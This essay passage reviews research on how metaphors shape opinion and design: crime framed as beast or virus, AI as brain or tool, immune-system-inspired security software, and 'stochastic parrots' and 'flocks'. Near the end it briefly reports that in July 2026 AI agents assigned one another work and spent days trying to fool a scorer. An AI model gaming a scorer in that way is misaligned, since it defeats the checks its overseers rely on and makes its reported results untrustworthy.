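Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, because people had earlier rated them at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100). In 2014 a new group rated them at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined their own new data with some of the other team's and counted the programmes as reform. They found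 that 34.0% of those who had read about a beast chose enforcement, against 29.6% of those who had read about a virus. Under the old classification, the beast group had chosen enforcement less often than the virus group.

A result that depends on reclassifying one answer is weak, even if there was a good reason to reclassify it. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left that answer out. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the two metaphors.

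Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also reported a successful replication, with 115 participants. But the effect was statistically significant only when they left out the answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, which were about a quarter of the total.

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 studies of political metaphors with 34,783 participants. They included only studies that compared a metaphor with a version that lacked one, which excluded the original Addison experiments. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, someone who read the metaphor would lean further in the direction it suggested than someone who did not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the metaphor had no effect.

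Metaphorical words had an effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a game by reporting who is ahead, whether or not the article uses sporting words. Metaphor alone may not explain the larger figure, because an article about who is ahead also contains different facts from one about tax policy. The larger figure is still more relevant to networks, because Kelly and Heylighen chose and ordered their facts to fit the comparison, as well as using the words "hive" and "brain".

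### Metaphors for AI

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like" and sorted the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each. About 1% compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief. People who chose a brain or a god tended to trust AI more, and those who chose a thief trusted it less, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, race and how much each person used AI.

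These differences were small. Background and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and the 20 metaphors added another three percentage points. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their data cannot show causation. For example, someone may call a chatbot a brain because they already trust it.

The brain in these answers also differed from a global brain. One person described "an external brain you can access", which people would consult, whereas they are supposed to be inside a global brain. About 2% of answers compared AI to a life form, such as a plant or an ecosystem, that might grow beyond human control. None of the 20 groups was a hive or a swarm.

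In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 American participants answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two further groups read about recommendation systems in human-like or neutral terms. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures, including whether people might lose control of AI.

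A fifth group read articles that openly warned of catastrophe. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single session of reading can change some views. Even for this group, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, claims that calling a system an "artificial brain" strongly affects what people expect of it. The results of Hou and colleagues suggest that reading such a phrase once has little effect, but they do not show what happens to people who see such phrases every day for years.

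None of these studies tested the words "hive", "swarm" or "organism", so claims about how the hive metaphor affects readers are guesses based on studies of other words. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give people the same account of the 1,200 OpenAI agents, calling them a hive mind in one version, a swarm in another and a set of programs in a third, then ask who should pay for the damage and whether shutting down the leading agent would have stopped it.

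### What the comparisons led people to do

Each of these experiments lasted a single sitting, whereas Heylighen worked with the comparison between society and an organism for decades. Historical evidence is better suited to studying such long-term influence, but it is easy to misread. According to *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, researchers who analyse political language usually examine more negative and extreme metaphors than those who run experiments. A striking phrase in an old book also proves little by itself, because the writer may have reached the conclusion first and added the phrase later.

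A forecast is stronger evidence of a metaphor's influence if it had no other obvious source. Mayer-Kress and Barczys, for example, expected internet traffic to change as a growing child's brain waves do, which a telephone engineer would have had no reason to predict. Heylighen's delivery tunnels are a less certain case. They correspond to blood vessels, but Dutch engineers were testing such tunnels anyway, so he might have predicted them without the body metaphor.

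Computer scientists also built a research programme on a comparison with the immune system. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest of the University of New Mexico, the theoretical immunologist Alan Perelson and two colleagues published a method, modelled on the thymus, for detecting altered files. This organ tests new immune cells and destroys those that react to the body's own tissues. Their program cuts the files it protects into short strings, generates random strings to serve as detectors, and discards every detector that matches the protected files. If a surviving detector later matches something in the files, the files must have changed, perhaps because of a virus.

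If each surviving detector has a 5% chance of matching a random change, one detector will miss the change 95% of the time, but 46 independent detectors will all miss it only about 9% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 46 times). A second computer with its own random detectors would also miss it about 9% of the time, so the chance that both miss it is below 1%. People benefit in the same way, because their immune systems differ and a germ that evades one person's defences may fail against another's.

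Two years later Forrest and other colleagues applied the idea to running programs. They recorded the short sequences of requests that a program, such as one that handles email, normally makes to the operating system, and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intruder. This method owed less to immunology, since the computer scientist Dorothy Denning had proposed in 1987 that intruders could be detected by their unusual behaviour.

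Some of these engineers changed their designs when a new theory appeared in immunology, which is the clearest sign that the field influenced them. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger argued that the body reacts to signs of damage rather than to everything foreign, which would explain why it tolerates food. In 2003 Uwe Aickelin and colleagues proposed security software on the same principle, which would raise the alarm when unfamiliar activity came with signs of harm. They wanted to avoid the many false alarms produced by software that reports everything unfamiliar, but they got the remedy from Matzinger.

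A metaphor can influence engineers without leading to good engineering. In 2005 Thomas Stibor and colleagues compared the thymus-inspired method with standard statistical methods and judged it poorly suited to finding anomalies.

A metaphor may also lead people to overlook dangers that have no counterpart in it. In 2002 Heylighen expected dominant companies to lose power over internet users. Four years earlier, Brin and Page, who had taken their idea from academic citations, had predicted that advertising would bias search engines. The brain metaphor may have hidden this problem from Heylighen, because neurons do not take money to strengthen a link. But a simpler explanation for Brin and Page's foresight is that they were building a search engine and could see how their competitors made money. Wells also called his encyclopaedia a brain and still worried that publishers and propagandists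 would capture it, so the metaphor does not prevent people from seeing such dangers.

### Politics that came first

Perhaps writers chose these metaphors because they suited political views they already held. The media historian Fred Turner provides much of the evidence in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), a study of the circle around the writer Stewart Brand. In 1968 Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which recommended tools and books, including Wiener's, to young Americans who were leaving the cities to live in communes. Many of them distrusted parties and elections, and hoped that small-scale technology and a shared state of mind would make government unnecessary.

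In 1985 Brand co-founded the WELL, an early online community. Kelly edited one of Brand's magazines and helped set up the WELL, and in 1993 became executive editor of the new magazine *Wired*. In *Out of Control* he praised beehives and networks with nobody in charge, an arrangement his friends had admired for 25 years. Turner also describes how *Wired* allied itself with Republicans such as Newt Gingrich, who wanted to deregulate telecommunications.

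Sally Wyatt, who studies the social side of technology, examined the language of *Wired* in a 2004 article, "Danger! Metaphors at Work in Economics, Geophysiology, and the Internet". The magazine's writers described the internet as a revolution, as evolution and as salvation. She argued that such metaphors express wishes about the future as well as describing the present. "Evolution", for example, makes the growth of the internet sound like something nobody decided, so there seems to be nobody to object to. John Perry Barlow, a member of the WELL, went further in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", telling governments that cyberspace was "an act of nature" and that they had no authority there.

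The history of the metaphors also supports this explanation. Spencer and Huxley both compared society to a body, but Spencer concluded that it needed less government and Huxley that it needed more. Wiener associated ant colonies with fascism, while Kelly associated beehives with freedom. If the metaphors had determined what people hoped for or feared, these writers should have agreed more often. In the 2015 crime experiment, political party made a much bigger difference than the metaphor did.

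Politics seems to explain why a writer welcomed or feared the network, but no political opinion implies that internet traffic will come to resemble brain waves, or that a security program should copy the thymus. The metaphor explains many of these details. In Turner's own account, the metaphor also shaped the politics, because the people around Brand had learned from cybernetics to see society as a web of information that could regulate itself.

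That picture had practical consequences in the communes. Turner reports that groups without formal rules often ended up following a charismatic member, and that women often did the traditional household work. A group has trouble objecting to such a leader if it believes nobody is in charge.

### Choosing a metaphor on purpose

Lawyers and officials have to compare new things to familiar ones to decide which existing rules apply. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published a review of 55 comparisons used for AI, including a brain, an organism, a black box and a tool. He argued that such comparisons can affect which problems researchers study, what reaches the political agenda and how courts extend old laws. In English law, for example, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. If a court compared a group of AI agents to a dangerous animal,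 the firm running them might be liable without having made any mistake, but it might owe nothing if the court compared them to independent contractors.

A good comparison can also fail to persuade judges. In 2005 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the regulator could exempt cable internet from rules that made telephone companies carry everyone's traffic. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it could not, and compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that says it doesn't offer delivery but brings pizzas to customers' houses. Most of his colleagues ruled that it could.

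Some critics of AI have tried to replace the usual metaphors with better ones. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together statistically likely words without understanding them. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI at Cambridge, extended the image to groups of AI agents, which he called a "stochastic flock". He wanted to draw attention to how mistakes can build up unseen when such systems act on one another's output, until something breaks. In his example, a town uses AI-written software to schedule rubbish collection and discovers that the requests have been going to a file that the program deletes every night. He also objected to the waste, since a beginner may use the whole flock to change one line of code.

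The new image differs from "hive mind" on agency and control. A flock of parrots has no plan, so responsibility stays with the companies that built and released it, which is useful for deciding legal liability. But the image would not have prepared people for July 2026, five months later, when agents assigned one another work and kept trying for days to fool a scorer. Those agents acted on goals and mistaken beliefs, which the image leaves out.

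Salvaggio himself came to doubt the image for other reasons, which he gives in *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests. He had defended the parrots to a group of AI agent designers in San Francisco, and realised that many listeners stop paying attention when they hear the phrase. One of his critics there was a researcher who uses the pronoun "we" because several AI agents form part of the researcher's identity. Salvaggio also worried about misrepresenting Bender's work, and after a strained exchange with her he could not tell whether they disagreed. He still held all his criticisms of AI agents, but wondered whether to express them differently.
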